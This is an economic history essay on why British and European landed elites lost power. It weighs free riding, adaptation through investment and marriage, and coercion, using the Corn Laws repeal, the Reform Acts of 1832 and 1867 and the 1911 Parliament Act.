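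Most British industrialists did not want a tariff either. They had industrialised first and could still sell to the Empire, although German and American competitors were catching up. Bankers and shipping companies made money from open trade and lobbied for it. Steelmakers campaigned for protection, as they did in other countries, and some manufacturers joined a Fair Trade League, but there were too few of them to offer landowners a bargain like the German one.

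Voters were a further obstacle. Since the campaign against the Corn Laws, many had associated free trade with cheap bread and political reform. Britain's electorate was also becoming larger and more urban, and most people in towns bought grain but did not sell it.

### Free riding, divided interests or a lack of allies?

These difficulties are easy to confuse because any of them could have kept landowners from getting a tariff. A binding agreement to share the cost of a campaign would have solved free riding, but many landowners would have refused to sign it if their interests were divided. If they lacked allies, they could all have signed and paid and still lost.

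The evidence for free riding is weak. Free riding should have been at least as serious a problem in Germany, where the League had to recruit hundreds of thousands of small farmers, yet German landowners overcame it. British landowners were few, rich and very unequal, which should have made it easier for them to act together. Some of them surely left the work to others, and nobody has measured how much they would have spent if everyone had paid. But free riding seems unlikely to explain the difference between the two countries.

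Divided interests explain more of why landed MPs did not use their majority to pass a protective tariff. Livestock farmers, for example, showed little enthusiasm for one. In 1911 the peers shared the aim of keeping their veto and disagreed only about tactics, namely how far to resist losing it. The disagreement over the tariff was more basic, because landowners were divided about whether protection was worth having. By the definitions used here, the tariff case is closer to adaptation than to a collective action failure.

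A lack of allies also hurt landowners. In the four countries Gourevitch studied, industrialists always got the tariff policy they wanted, while landowners won protection only where heavy industry wanted it too. American farmers were efficient enough not to need a grain tariff, but they wanted cheaper credit, lower railway charges and cheaper manufactured goods. Although farming employed more Americans than any other sector, farmers lost most of these disputes to an alliance of industry and banks.

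Four countries are too few to settle the question. A more serious problem, which Gourevitch admits, is that he could also have found plausible economic reasons for British farmers to demand protection or German farmers to oppose it. He answers that the groups with the most urgent need tended to win. That fits the Junkers, who had few alternatives to grain, but it is easier to judge how urgent a group's need was once we know whether it won.

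He also suggests that the tariff decision affected how long landowners kept their power. The Junkers kept many of their privileges, while British landowners lost most of what they had left, including control of county government in 1888. Some of his evidence is doubtful. For example, he lists the secret ballot among the British changes, but Parliament introduced it in 1872, before the worst of the fall in grain prices.

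From 1903 Joseph Chamberlain, a former manufacturer, campaigned in Britain for something like the German bargain, with duties on both foreign food and foreign manufactured goods, and lower rates for the Empire. His proposal split the Conservatives, and they lost the 1906 election by a landslide to Liberals who warned of more expensive bread. Other issues contributed to the defeat, so it doesn't clearly show that voters rejected the duties. But more than three-quarters of people in England and Wales lived in towns by then, and even a united landed class with industrial allies would have had to persuade them to pay more for food.

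## Did landowners choose to adapt?

Investments outside farming gave some British landowners less reason to want a grain tariff in the late 1870s. Such investments may also have helped end an earlier grain tariff, the Corn Laws, which Parliament repealed in 1846. By one estimate, the landed aristocracy and gentry then made up about 80% of Parliament and could easily have blocked repeal. The political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey (1991), in *Specific factors, capital markets, portfolio diversification and free trade*, argues that many of them no longer had much reason to do so.

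Suppose that a landowner gets £10,000 a year from farm rents and £5,000 from coal and railway shares. If free trade lowers his rents by 5%, he loses £500. If it also raises his other income by 10%, he gains £500 and has no reason to fight it. In general, he gains from free trade if

b × N > a × F

Here F is the landowner's income from farmland, a is the share of F he would lose under free trade, N is his other income, and b is the proportion by which free trade would raise N. Even if he only becomes indifferent to free trade, this matters politically because the tariff has one fewer defender.

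Landowners had earned income of this kind for centuries. Of 158 peerage families between 1560 and 1639, a quarter profited from mines on their estates, and 63% put money into trade, colonies or industry. Yet their successors kept supporting grain tariffs until the 1840s. Schonhardt-Bailey suggests that the sums may have been too small to matter, and that eighteenth-century industry sold mostly to British customers. A landowner whose coal heated British homes had little to gain from foreign trade. Exports and railways changed this from the 1830s.

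### The repeal of the Corn Laws

Grain prices fell at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, and in 1815 Parliament responded by banning imports of foreign wheat until the British price reached 80 shillings a quarter (about 220 kilograms). Londoners rioted over the law. In 1828 Parliament replaced the ban with a sliding scale of duties. Importers paid almost 35 shillings a quarter when British wheat cost 52 shillings or less, but only one shilling when it cost 73 or more.

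From 1838 the Anti-Corn Law League, a middle-class movement with strong support from manufacturers, campaigned for repeal. Its leader, Richard Cobden, promised cheaper food, more exports and international peace. The MP Charles Villiers proposed repeal every year, and in 1842 he lost by 393 votes to 90. Landowners organised too. In 1844 the Duke of Richmond founded a protection society, nicknamed the Anti-League, which largely took over from the local Conservative associations in the rural counties.

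Sir Robert Peel became prime minister in 1841, leading a Conservative Party committed to protecting farming. In late 1845, after disease had ruined much of Ireland's potato crop, he asked his cabinet to lift the grain duties, but most of his colleagues resisted. Lord John Russell, who led the opposition Whigs, then publicly backed repeal. Peel resigned in December but returned to office that month after Russell failed to form a government. In January 1846 he announced that he would lower the duties over three years, leaving only one shilling per quarter of grain from February 1849.

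Peel's Conservative opponents, led by Lord George Bentinck and Benjamin Disraeli, said that repeal would destroy Britain's "territorial constitution", meaning government by landed families. According to Schonhardt-Bailey's later book, *From the Corn Laws to Free Trade*, only a third of Conservative MPs supported the bill. It passed the Commons in May by 327 votes to 229 because the Whigs backed it. The Duke of Wellington persuaded the House of Lords to accept it on 25 June. That night, angry Conservatives joined Whigs and Radicals to defeat Peel on an Irish bill, and he resigned. His followers eventually helped form the Liberal Party, and the Conservatives did not win another majority until 1874.

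Many landowners must have voted for repeal. If 80% of the 658 MPs came from landed families, only about 130 did not. Even if all 130 supported the bill, nearly 200 of its 327 votes came from landowners.

### Did coal and railways weaken support for the Corn Laws?

Landowners had several ways to profit from the railway booms of the 1830s and 1840s. They made up about 18% of the subscribers to new railway companies in 1844–45, on a cautious estimate that counts everyone described as a gentleman. Some companies reserved shares for landowners because their names discouraged neighbours from opposing the line. Companies also paid an average of twice the market price for the land they crossed. The railways increased demand for coal, and British coal output roughly tripled between 1830 and 1850. Mining companies typically paid the landowner sixpence to ninepence a ton, and a few gentry families got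 half their income from minerals.

To find out whether such investments affected votes in Parliament, Schonhardt-Bailey used income tax returns to score each constituency:

score = (income from trade and manufacturing − income from rural land) ÷ total taxed income

A constituency whose income came entirely from land would score −1, and one whose income came entirely from trade and manufacturing would score +1. For towns, she also counted income from urban land as non-agricultural. She then compared the scores with MPs' votes, allowing for party, the local economy and the effects of the 1832 electoral reform. MPs from higher-scoring constituencies were more likely to vote for repeal in 1846, and the pattern was too strong to be explained by chance.

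She also took 1% samples of the death duty registers, which listed what people left when they died. The share of people who owned company stock rose from 3.7% in 1830 to 12.5% in 1850. Votes for repeal were again more common where people held more stock, though the link was weaker.

These samples contain only about 6 stockholders in 1830 and 23 in 1850, not all of them landowners. Britain had no income tax between 1816 and 1842, so the scores for the 1846 votes come from tax returns made in 1856, a decade after the votes.

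A constituency could also score highly because manufacturers had moved in, even if no landowner there had bought shares. Schonhardt-Bailey recognises this problem. If landowners' investments changed votes, support for repeal should have been strongest where the scores rose most. But the results for change over time are weak and inconsistent. The expected pattern appears only in rural counties in the tax data, and only in towns in the death duty data.

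Schonhardt-Bailey found that MPs' own incomes were shifting from land to business too slowly to explain the vote, and concluded that MPs were responding to their constituents. There is good evidence that MPs from less agricultural places favoured repeal. There is weaker evidence that landowners in those places had changed their minds because of their investments, though the railway and coal figures make it plausible.

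### Famine, ideas and fear of unrest

Investments cannot explain why repeal came in 1846. The Commons rejected it by 132 votes in 1845 and approved it by 98 a year later, and few landowners could have changed their investments in that time. The potato disease explains the timing much better. But temporarily suspending the duties would have been enough to let in emergency supplies. Peel's bill made the change permanent and phased it in over three years, so he needed some reason beyond the famine to go that far.

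Economic theory may have been that reason. Peel had read the leading economists on rents, wages and taxes, although he voted against repeal every year until 1845. The economist Douglas Irwin considers such ideas the key to Peel's decision, according to *Critical Juncture Theory and the Repeal of the British Corn Laws*, a survey of the debate. This explains Peel's conversion better than it explains the votes of the nearly 200 landowners who sided with him, many of them Whigs.

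Moral and religious arguments were also common, as Çelikkol describes in *On the Repeal of the Corn Laws, 1846*, but it is hard to tell how many MPs they persuaded. *One case to rule them all* (2009), a review of Schonhardt-Bailey's book, highlights her finding that MPs voted as their constituents' delegates but defended their votes as independent judgement. Speeches about principle are therefore doubtful evidence of why anyone voted for repeal. Her book gives weight to ideas and public opinion as well as investments.

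Fear of unrest seems less important. Britain was more turbulent in 1842, when strikes spread through the industrial districts, but Peel kept the Corn Laws that year. Good harvests had calmed the agitation by 1844. Some landowners may still have worried about unrest in another hungry winter, but if fear had been the main cause, repeal should have come earlier.

Diversification seems to have made repeal easier to accept for landowners who would otherwise have fought it. But diversification did not put repeal on the agenda, and most Conservative MPs still voted against it.

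### Why some Prussian lords freed their serfs sooner

Prussian lords gave up their right to peasants' unpaid labour, a more basic privilege than a tariff. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, reforming officials abolished serfdom in law, making all peasants personally free from 1810. Most still owed their lord labour and other dues. An ordinance of 1821 let peasants with hereditary rights to their land end these dues by paying 25 times the dues' annual value, in money or land.

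In practice, lords had a lot of influence over how quickly peasants were freed. Lords and peasants negotiated the terms, and the local officials who handled the cases tended to sympathise with the nobility. By 1848, many more peasants had been freed in some counties than in others.

Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation*, argue that lords with industrial property had a reason to hurry. An overseer can force a serf to plough, but it is much harder to punish someone into doing careful, skilled work. Free workers who keep their wages have a reason to take care and learn a trade. The economists describe production with a standard equation:

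Y = A × H^(1−α) × K^α

Y is output, A is the level of technology, H is effective labour, K is the capital owned by the elite, and α is the share of output that goes to capital when labour is free. Under serfdom, the elite takes everything except what the serfs need to live. Under free labour, it takes only the share α, but output is larger because people work better.

Suppose serfs produce 100 and need 40 to live, so their lord keeps 60. If α is one half, he keeps half of what free workers produce, so he is better off with them once they produce more than 120. Better work raises output more when workers have more machinery, so above some level of capital per worker, lords gain from freeing their serfs even without compensation.

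To test this, Ashraf and colleagues counted water mills in 261 Prussian counties in 1819. Nobles owned nearly all the mills, and counties with more mills tended to have more factories thirty years later. The share of the eligible rural population that had bought out its dues by 1848 ranged from zero to 52% across counties and averaged 6%.

More peasants had been freed in counties with more mills. One standard deviation more mills went with 0.24 standard deviations more emancipation, or 0.21 after accounting for many other differences between counties. A standard deviation measures how much counties typically differ from the average.

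Peasants in counties with more mills paid less for their freedom, by about 0.14 standard deviations, which suggests that lords there were more willing to let them go. If the peasants had simply been more eager to buy their freedom, because they could find better work, lords could have charged them more. One such lord was Johann Gottlob Nathusius, a tobacco manufacturer who bought three estates in 1810–11 and built factories on them. According to his daughter, he insisted on cheap terms for his peasants. But he was a businessman who had become a landowner, so his case is little evidence of how old noble families behaved.

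The main result weakened when the economists compared only counties within the same province. The link between mills and emancipation shrank to 0.08 and could easily have been due to chance. They argue that mills are a rough measure of industrial capital, and that comparisons within provinces discard useful variation. The link between mills and lower payments survived this test, at 0.10.

Mills accounted for about 11% of the differences in emancipation that the full analysis explained. Uprisings accounted for under 1%, but peasants in Prussia hardly rebelled between the reforms and 1848, so the data provide little evidence about the effect of fear of revolt.

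These Prussian lords did adapt, and they kept their power. Many freed peasants had to hand over between a third and two-thirds of their land and then work for wages on the same estates. Until 1842, moving to another municipality also required an official permit and a large fee. Lords with industrial interests gave up a form of control that had become less useful to them.

### Why more landowners did not go into business

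British landowners had the money to lead industrialisation, and many owned the land that mines, canals and railways needed. Yet only 2.3% of the founders of large British industrial firms between 1750 and 1850 came from the peerage and gentry, while 85% came from the middle class. The upper class produced very few founders relative to its wealth, though not relative to its size, since it was only about 1.4% of the population.

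*Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2008) explains this by how families raised their children. In their model, parents can put effort into making a child more patient, or into teaching the child to enjoy leisure, for example through music and riding. They choose whatever suits the life they expect the child to lead.

Before industrialisation, a craftsman spent years as a poorly paid apprentice and employee before he could open his own shop. Patience makes such a life easier to bear. In the model, the benefit of instilling more patience is proportional to

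log(w₂ / w₁)

where w₁ is income early in adult life and w₂ is income later. If income doubles, this is about 0.69. A landowner's rents were much the same throughout his life, so for him it is the logarithm of 1, which is zero. His parents had no economic reason to teach him to wait.

They had more reason to teach him to enjoy his free time. The share of their time that people in the model choose to spend working is

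n = 1/A − m/(1 − m)

with a minimum of zero. A, which is at least 1, is the taste for leisure. The fraction m is how much of the full rent a landlord still collects if he does no work at all, and for someone who lives on wages it is zero. With A at 1.25, a craftsman works 80% of the time. A landlord with the same tastes who could collect a third of his rent without working would work only 30% of the time. Since his children will have plenty of leisure too, he teaches them to enjoy it, and they work even less.

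These differences matter little until industry offers high returns to people who save and work hard. In the economists' simulation, craftsmen start investing at once, while landowners keep living off their rents and soon fall behind. The craftsmen's descendants then inherit capital and develop a taste for leisure themselves. Doepke and Zilibotti call this the Buddenbrooks effect, after Thomas Mann's novel about the decline of a merchant family. It fits a study of 1,149 British business leaders, in which third-generation owners built up wealth more slowly than founders.

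The career choices of Cambridge graduates are some of the best evidence for the theory. Many were landowners' younger sons, who would not inherit an estate and needed an occupation. From 1752 to 1849, about 60% went into the Church and none into business or banking. Even in the next half-century, only 7% went into business or banking. These figures may exaggerate the aversion to business, because a son who wanted to be a merchant had little reason to go to Cambridge.

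Doepke and Zilibotti infer landowners' tastes from their behaviour, but other motives could have produced it. A gentleman who went into trade risked losing the respect of his peers, even if he would have enjoyed the work. Doepke and Zilibotti answer that gentlemanly habits spread to the middle classes after aristocratic privileges had lost much of their value. Landowners may also have been content with what they had, since average rents per acre roughly tripled between 1790 and 1878.

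Landed families with little interest in business bought many railway shares, since a shareholder does not have to run a railway. Similarly, most landowners with coal leased it to mining companies for a payment per ton. This kind of investment could give a landowner a reason to favour free trade without making him an industrialist.

### Entail and debt

Many landowners could not have moved their fortunes into industry even if they had wanted to. Most large estates were settled, or entailed, so their current owners could not sell or divide them. Owners could usually borrow against the land, and many did. In 1847 one observer claimed that between half and two-thirds of English land was mortgaged.

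Doepke and Zilibotti take this debt as a sign of impatience, because much of it paid for houses, entertainment and marriage settlements. But landowners themselves kept renewing entails so that their grandchildren would inherit the estate, which suggests they did care about the future. Perhaps they were patient about land but careless with money, or did not trust their heirs.

Entail kept estates together but made it harder to leave farming in time. In 1882 Parliament gave landowners much wider powers to sell, on condition that trustees held the proceeds for the family. By then cheap imported grain was already bringing rents down, so many families sold land after its most profitable years.

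### Heiresses and company boards

Marriage was a faster way to get new money. In 1895 the 9th Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, whose family had made its fortune in American railways, and received $2.5 million in railway stock. Lines like the Vanderbilts' carried Midwestern grain to the Atlantic ports, so the duke shared in the profits of a trade that was lowering English rents.

Dozens of peers married Americans before the First World War. Others married into families that had made money in British industry or in the Empire. The Sassoons, for example, were merchants from Baghdad who built a business across India and China. Several moved to England and married into the aristocracy. A marriage like this could save a family's estate, but it didn't help other landowners. It also brought new families into the upper class, which makes it harder to say whether the old elite survived.

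From the 1880s, more and more aristocrats became company directors, usually after their families had got into difficulty. Cannadine found that all the landowners on company boards were impoverished except Lords Rothschild and Glenconner, who came from business families in banking and chemicals respectively. If taking directorships had been a well-timed adaptation to the new economy, the richest landowners should have done it first.

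### Did the landowners who adapted hurt the rest?

Adaptation explains why some landed families did better than others, but too few adapted to keep the class at the top of the wealth distribution. Of 189 people who died between 1809 and 1858 with over £1 million, 95% were landowners. Of the 273 millionaires who died between 1900 and 1939, only 7% were. The second figure is probably too low, because probate records before 1926 left out settled land, but this is unlikely to explain most of the fall.

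Even limited adaptation could weaken landowners politically as a class, because a landowner could stop caring about the Corn Laws without building a factory. But repeal did little damage to landowners for a generation, though Disraeli and Bentinck had expected a quick collapse. Rents per acre rose by 37% between 1850 and 1878, and landed families still dominated the Commons in the 1860s.

The losses came later and fell mainly on other people. When imports of American grain surged in the 1870s, squires who depended on wheat rents could not restore protection without the support of landowners who had diversified. Tenant farmers were in an even worse position. Peel had offered loans for draining fields to make repeal easier for farmers to accept, but many of those on poorer grain land emigrated to the United States soon after repeal.

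Landowners who adapted therefore hastened the decline of those who could not, since the bill to repeal the Corn Laws would have failed in 1846 without landowners' votes. But they probably did not decide the final outcome. Parliament gave the vote to many urban workers in 1867, and the Corn Laws would probably not have survived long after that.

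## Were landowners forced to give up power?

Landowners dominated the British Parliament when it first reformed its own elections in 1832. They still dominated it, though less so, when it gave many urban workers the vote in 1867. They could have blocked both reforms. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer people the vote mainly because they feared revolution.

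Acemoglu and Robinson built a formal model to explain why an elite that fears a revolt might have to share power. Taxing itself and giving the money to the poor while it goes on governing might not be enough.

### Why a frightened elite might hand over votes

The model divides society into a rich minority who govern and a poor majority who cannot vote. The poor are usually too disorganised to revolt, but occasionally, perhaps in a slump or after a lost war, they could. The rich then either extend the vote or keep power and pay the poor something. The poor see the offer and decide whether to revolt.

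In the model, a revolt always succeeds but destroys part of the country's wealth, so the poor will accept a good enough offer instead. But the rich have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed, and the poor know this. If the poor get the vote, they can set future taxes themselves instead of relying on a promise from the rich.

Let y be what a poor person receives in each period without any help, T the most that the rich can transfer to him, and R what he would receive in each period after a revolt. The chance that a revolt is possible in any given period is q, and β is again the discount factor, or how much people care about the future. Temporary payments fail to prevent a revolt if

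y + (1 − β + βq) × T < R

The poor are sure to be paid today, which has a weight of 1 − β. In the future, which has a weight of β, they will be paid only if the threat returns, which has a probability of q.

Suppose that y is 40, T is 20, R is 55 and β is 0.9. In a democracy the poor would vote themselves the full transfer every period and receive 60, so they would prefer democracy to a revolt, which would give them 55. If a revolt is possible in one period out of five, temporary payments bring their average to only 45.6, and the rich have to extend the vote to prevent a revolt. If it is possible in four periods out of five, payments bring the average to 56.4, and the poor don't revolt. Payments are enough to prevent a revolt only if one is possible in at least about 72% of periods.

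Elites therefore extend the vote when threats are rare, but make payments instead when threats are frequent. Acemoglu and Robinson use this odd result to explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, created a welfare state long before it became a full democracy. German workers were organised well enough to keep the payments going.

*Our Argument*, a chapter of Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 book, explains why threats from the poor tend not to last. The poor are a threat only while they organise, despite the temptation to leave the risk to others, and the army can't stop them. People who have informal power today may not have it next year, so they have good reason to exchange it for formal power while they can.

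The model also contains a collective action failure, which the 2000 article mentions only in a footnote. Greater inequality makes revolt more attractive and harder to prevent with temporary payments. The rich might be better off as a group if they stopped getting richer before inequality reached a dangerous level. But each rich person decides separately how much to save, so nobody limits their saving to prevent a revolt.

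In other respects the model assumes that groups can act together. It treats the rich as one player because their interests are identical, and the poor as one player because a revolutionary government could deny a share to anyone who did not take part. The model can therefore explain why a united elite might give up power, but it cannot show whether disunity made landowners do so sooner.

### When part of the elite gains from reform

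Lizzeri and Persico (2004) offer a rival explanation that does not involve a threat. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, they argue that many people who already had the vote stood to gain from sharing it, because politicians with few voters to please could win elections by handing out jobs and favours.

Suppose that 100 people can vote and that 40 of them are swing voters, who might support either side. A politician can spend £100 either on favours worth £2.50 to each swing voter or on a sewer worth £1.50 to everybody. He chooses the favours, and the other 60 voters get nothing. If the electorate doubles, there are 80 swing voters and he can offer them only £1.25 each, so the sewer wins him more votes. The 60 voters who used to get nothing are now £1.50 better off. They were a majority of the old electorate, so they would have voted for doubling it.

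Nineteenth-century Britain urgently needed sewers. Life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years in the 1830s, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32. Disease spread from poor districts to rich ones, so voters had a selfish interest in clean water for everybody. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, water and paved roads.

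Spending on poor relief, by contrast, fell from 2% of national income in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. This is a problem for Acemoglu and Robinson, whose model predicts that the poor will use their votes to redistribute money. They point out that taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927 and became more progressive. Income inequality in England and Wales also fell between 1871 and 1901. But much of the tax increase came decades after the reforms, so little of it could have reassured the people who rioted in 1831.

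Lizzeri and Persico say that policy moved in a direction that the commercial and urban elite favoured, but not necessarily the landed elite. Even if they are right that most of those who already had the vote gained, many landowners may have lost. They also accept that fear of revolution may have contributed, and present their explanation as an addition to that theory.

### The Reform Act of 1832

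Before 1832 at most 3% of the English population could vote. Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham had no MPs of their own, while some places with hardly any inhabitants had two. In these "rotten boroughs" a patron, typically a large landowner, chose the MPs. One official estimated in 1827 that patrons or the government directly controlled 276 of the 658 seats in the House of Commons. Patrons could also sell their boroughs, and Gatton sold for £180,000 in 1830.

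Earl Grey became prime minister in November 1830. He led the Whigs, who wanted limited reform, while most Tories wanted none. Both parties consisted largely of landowners and believed that landowners should govern. Grey told the House of Lords that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He did not want to create a democracy, and said he wanted to preserve the existing order.

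Grey's reform bill passed its first major vote in the Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Grey then called an election, which the Whigs won easily, but the Lords rejected the bill that autumn. When they obstructed a revised version in May 1832, Grey offered to resign. Riots and protests broke out in the industrial towns, and the Duke of Wellington tried and failed to form a Tory government. King William IV then promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill if necessary. The Tory lords gave way to avoid losing their majority, and the bill became law in June.

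The 1832 Reform Act moved seats from rotten boroughs to industrial towns and to the counties. It gave the vote to better-off householders in towns and to larger tenant farmers, which raised the electorate to between 4% and 6% of the English population. Farm labourers and most industrial workers still could not vote.

This is a problem for the simple model. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that giving the vote to only part of the population would be useless in that model, because the poor would still be a minority of voters and could not make the elite keep its promises. They suggest adding a middle class. The elite could then stop a revolt by winning over the middle class, which would leave the workers without leaders or allies. This version fits Grey's actions better, but it means the rioters and the new voters were largely different people.

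### Did riots win the 1831 election?

The largest wave of rural unrest came just before Grey's election victory. From August 1830, landless farm labourers in southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and demanded money from farmers and landowners. They signed many of their threatening letters with the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. The labourers protested mostly about wages and unemployment, and few seem to have had any clear aim concerning Parliament.

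In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) used these Swing riots to test whether fear made people support reform. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of each constituency's seats won in 1831 by Whigs and a small number of more radical reformers, allowing for how the constituency had voted before and for many other differences.

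Each additional riot was associated with an increase of about 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. The average share rose from 42.9% in the 1830 election to 56.6% in 1831, and Aidt and Franck estimate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. They call this about half of the rise, but 5.2 points out of 13.7 is closer to two-fifths.

Riots could have been more common in places that were already turning towards reform. To check this, Aidt and Franck looked at the 1830 election, which took place before most of the riots, and found that the number of later riots did not predict its results. They also used the fact that the unrest spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, a village in Kent. Walking time from Sevenoaks helps predict how many riots a place had, but should have little to do with how its voters felt about reform. The estimates from this and another method were two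 to five times as large, enough to explain all of the reformers' gain.

Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, disputes these larger estimates, arguing that they are so large only because Aidt and Franck assumed that each extra riot had the same effect everywhere. He concludes that the historical evidence does not support the claims that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill or that fear of revolution led people to vote for the Whigs. The smaller estimates could still mean that riots helped the Whigs somewhat, but a voter who saw hungry labourers burning haystacks might have supported reform out of sympathy for them or anger at the Tories rather than fear.

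### Why MPs voted for the 1832 reform

The March 1831 vote is a good place to compare explanations for why MPs supported the bill, because it passed by only one vote. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck study the 466 English MPs who voted that night. They compare the influence of violence in each MP's county with that of peaceful demonstrations, petitions from his constituency and his own political interests.

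Violence in the countryside made no clear difference to how MPs voted. In an analysis of urban violence alone, an extra 10,000 participants was associated with a rise of 24 percentage points in the chance that an MP supported the bill. But this link was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included peaceful agitation for reform. Demonstrations and petitions for reform remained significant, which suggests that MPs responded more to public opinion than to fear.

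The distinction between peaceful and violent protest is not clear-cut, because a peaceful crowd of several thousand can also alarm an MP, and many towns had both kinds of protest. Aidt and Franck also estimate that between eight and eleven more MPs would have supported the bill if every MP had experienced fairly high rather than fairly low urban violence. The bill had a majority of one, so even a minor cause could have decided the result.

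Self-interest mattered too. Among MPs of the same party and in otherwise similar circumstances, those who represented landowners were 27 percentage points more likely to back the bill. It gave more seats to the counties, where landowners had a lot of influence, and changed the voting rules there in their favour. Surprisingly, MPs from boroughs that were about to lose their seats were no more likely to oppose the bill once party was taken into account.

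For these landowners, supporting reform looks like adaptation, because they could exchange an indefensible system of rotten boroughs for one in which they would still have most of the power. Others responded to danger by resisting reform. In *How to Get the Snowball Rolling and Extend the Franchise*, Aidt and Franck find that the threat of revolution may have persuaded reluctant Whigs to support reform, but seems to have made Tories more determined to oppose it.

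The final surrender in the Lords is easier to explain. The Tory peers still opposed the bill in May 1832, but they gave way because they would otherwise have lost their majority as well. They were coerced, whether or not a revolution was likely. Some historians think it was unlikely, and one has argued that radicals were bluffing, but a bluff can work as well as a real threat if its targets believe it.

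### The Reform Act of 1867

Acemoglu and Robinson give a similar account of the second Reform Act. An economic slump had increased hardship, and in July 1866 a reform meeting in London's Hyde Park turned into a riot. The following year a Conservative government extended the vote to many urban workers. The electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and workers became a majority of voters in every urban constituency.

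One argument that the Conservatives were forced to pass the Act is that they lost the next election to the Liberals, so they can hardly have passed it for their own advantage. But *The political consequences of franchise extension* (Berlinski and Dewan, 2011) found no evidence that the new voters caused the Liberals' success. This weakens the argument, though it isn't evidence of what the Conservatives expected.

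Share prices fell in response to reform, according to a study by Turner and Zhan cited in an early draft of Aidt and Franck's *Democratization under the threat of revolution*. If investors had believed that reform saved the country from revolution, prices should have risen. Investors may simply have disliked the prospect of working-class voters, but they do not seem to have feared a revolution more than that.

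Many writers, from Victorian times onwards, have called the 1867 Act an accident. Carlisle, in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, largely agrees, and describes several unrelated events in high politics that together made reform seem inevitable. According to the Reviews in History article *Democracy and the Vote in British politics, 1848-1867*, many MPs wanted the Act to be a "resting place", meaning a rule about who could vote that they could defend against demands for further extensions. But Parliament roughly doubled the electorate again in 1884.

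Giving workers the vote did not quickly remove aristocrats from office. *Franchise Extension and the British Aristocracy* (Berlinski, Dewan and Van Coppenolle, 2014) examined the make-up of the cabinet and the backgrounds of MPs. It used the sudden growth of the electorate to separate the effect of the new voters from other differences between constituencies, and found that extending the vote had no causal effect on the aristocracy's political role. The political theorist Harold Laski had suggested as much in 1928.

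This method could miss a change that affected every constituency equally, such as a party deciding to look for different kinds of candidates. Even so, the result fits the slow decline in the number of landed MPs and ministers. Landowners had given up formal power over who could vote, but workers kept electing them for years. The Act did not change the informal power they had through their wealth, social position and hold on the parties. If MPs expected this, they expected to lose less from the concession than the elite does in the model, where the poor take over the government at once.

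### The Lords' veto, 1909–1911

The crisis of 1909 to 1911 took away the House of Lords' veto over most laws, a power that landowners could not win back at elections. It began as a dispute over the Liberal government's 1909 "People's Budget" and grew into one over whether the Lords should be able to veto laws at all. The government introduced a bill to end the veto over most laws and threatened to create hundreds of new peers to pass it if the existing ones would not. Grey's government had made a similar threat in 1832.

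The peers who opposed the bill split over how to respond to this threat. Some thought they should yield and at least keep new members out of the House, while others wanted to resist to the end. In August 1911 the Lords passed the bill by 131 votes to 114, and it became the Parliament Act. The bill would have failed if nine of the peers who voted for it had voted against it.

The bill's passage was not clearly a collective action failure, even though most peers wanted to keep the veto, they disagreed about tactics, and the vote was close. Uniting to defeat the bill would have saved the veto only if the government was bluffing about creating new peers. If it was serious, unity would have left the old peers worse off, because the new peers would have passed the bill soon afterwards and the old peers would have lost control of the House as well as the veto.

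The peers who wanted to yield had their own collective action problem. A peer who hated the bill but dreaded hundreds of new colleagues would have been happiest if it passed without his vote. But if too many peers had left it to others to vote for the bill, it would have failed, and the government would have had to carry out its threat to create the new peers. The bill passed by only 17 votes, so this could easily have happened.

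Adaptation could explain the result if the peers who yielded expected to do well without the veto, perhaps because they had moved much of their wealth out of land. We can't tell from the totals how rich they were or what they owned. But even a peer who owned only farmland had a good reason to yield because of the threat, so adaptation isn't needed to explain why the bill passed.

Coercion is therefore the best explanation of the vote itself. The threat came from the government's formal power to change who sat in the Lords, and did not depend on riots. Landed families had lost their majority in the Commons 26 years earlier, so they could not bring down the government themselves. Earlier losses had made this defeat very hard to avoid, and the peers were mainly choosing what form it would take.

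### Nobles who gave up their own privileges

Swedish nobles voted in 1865 to abolish their own chamber of parliament, giving up formal power that they had held by birth, but they may have acted under pressure. *Our Argument* quotes an account by Tilton, who describes crowds thronging around the chamber during the final vote, which he dates to 1866. He concludes that Sweden became a democracy without a revolution, "but not without the threat of a revolution".

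Those crowds might have frightened the Swedish nobles, or just shown them how popular the reform was. The British evidence from 1831 suggests that politicians can respond to peaceful support as well as to violence. And if the nobles expected to win plenty of seats in the new parliament, as British landowners won after 1832, they were adapting to the reform. So the Swedish vote is weaker evidence of generosity or fear than it might seem.

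French nobles renounced their privileges on 4 August 1789, after the revolution had begun. Some may have been sincere, but they were giving up what they were likely to lose anyway, so their renunciation is weaker evidence of a free choice than an earlier offer would have been.

French history also casts doubt on one of the model's assumptions, that an elite cannot take the vote back. A revolution in 1848 led to votes for all men, but new restrictions in 1850 took the vote away from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the next year. *Our Argument* accepts that coups happen, but says that democracy becomes harder to overthrow once people have built parties and trade unions around it. The French had had little time to build them. An elite that gives up power under threat may try to regain it later, as planters in the American South did after the Civil War.

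Aidt and Jensen found that extensions of the vote in Europe also tended to follow revolutions abroad. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, an article on Democratic Audit, reports that a revolution raised the odds of reform in neighbouring countries by 75%. If the chance of reform was 10% in an ordinary year, this would raise it to about 16%, a sizeable increase that would still leave most revolutions without a reform next door. The effect was stronger in countries that were close by or shared a language with the revolutionaries.

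### Land reform by revolution and occupation

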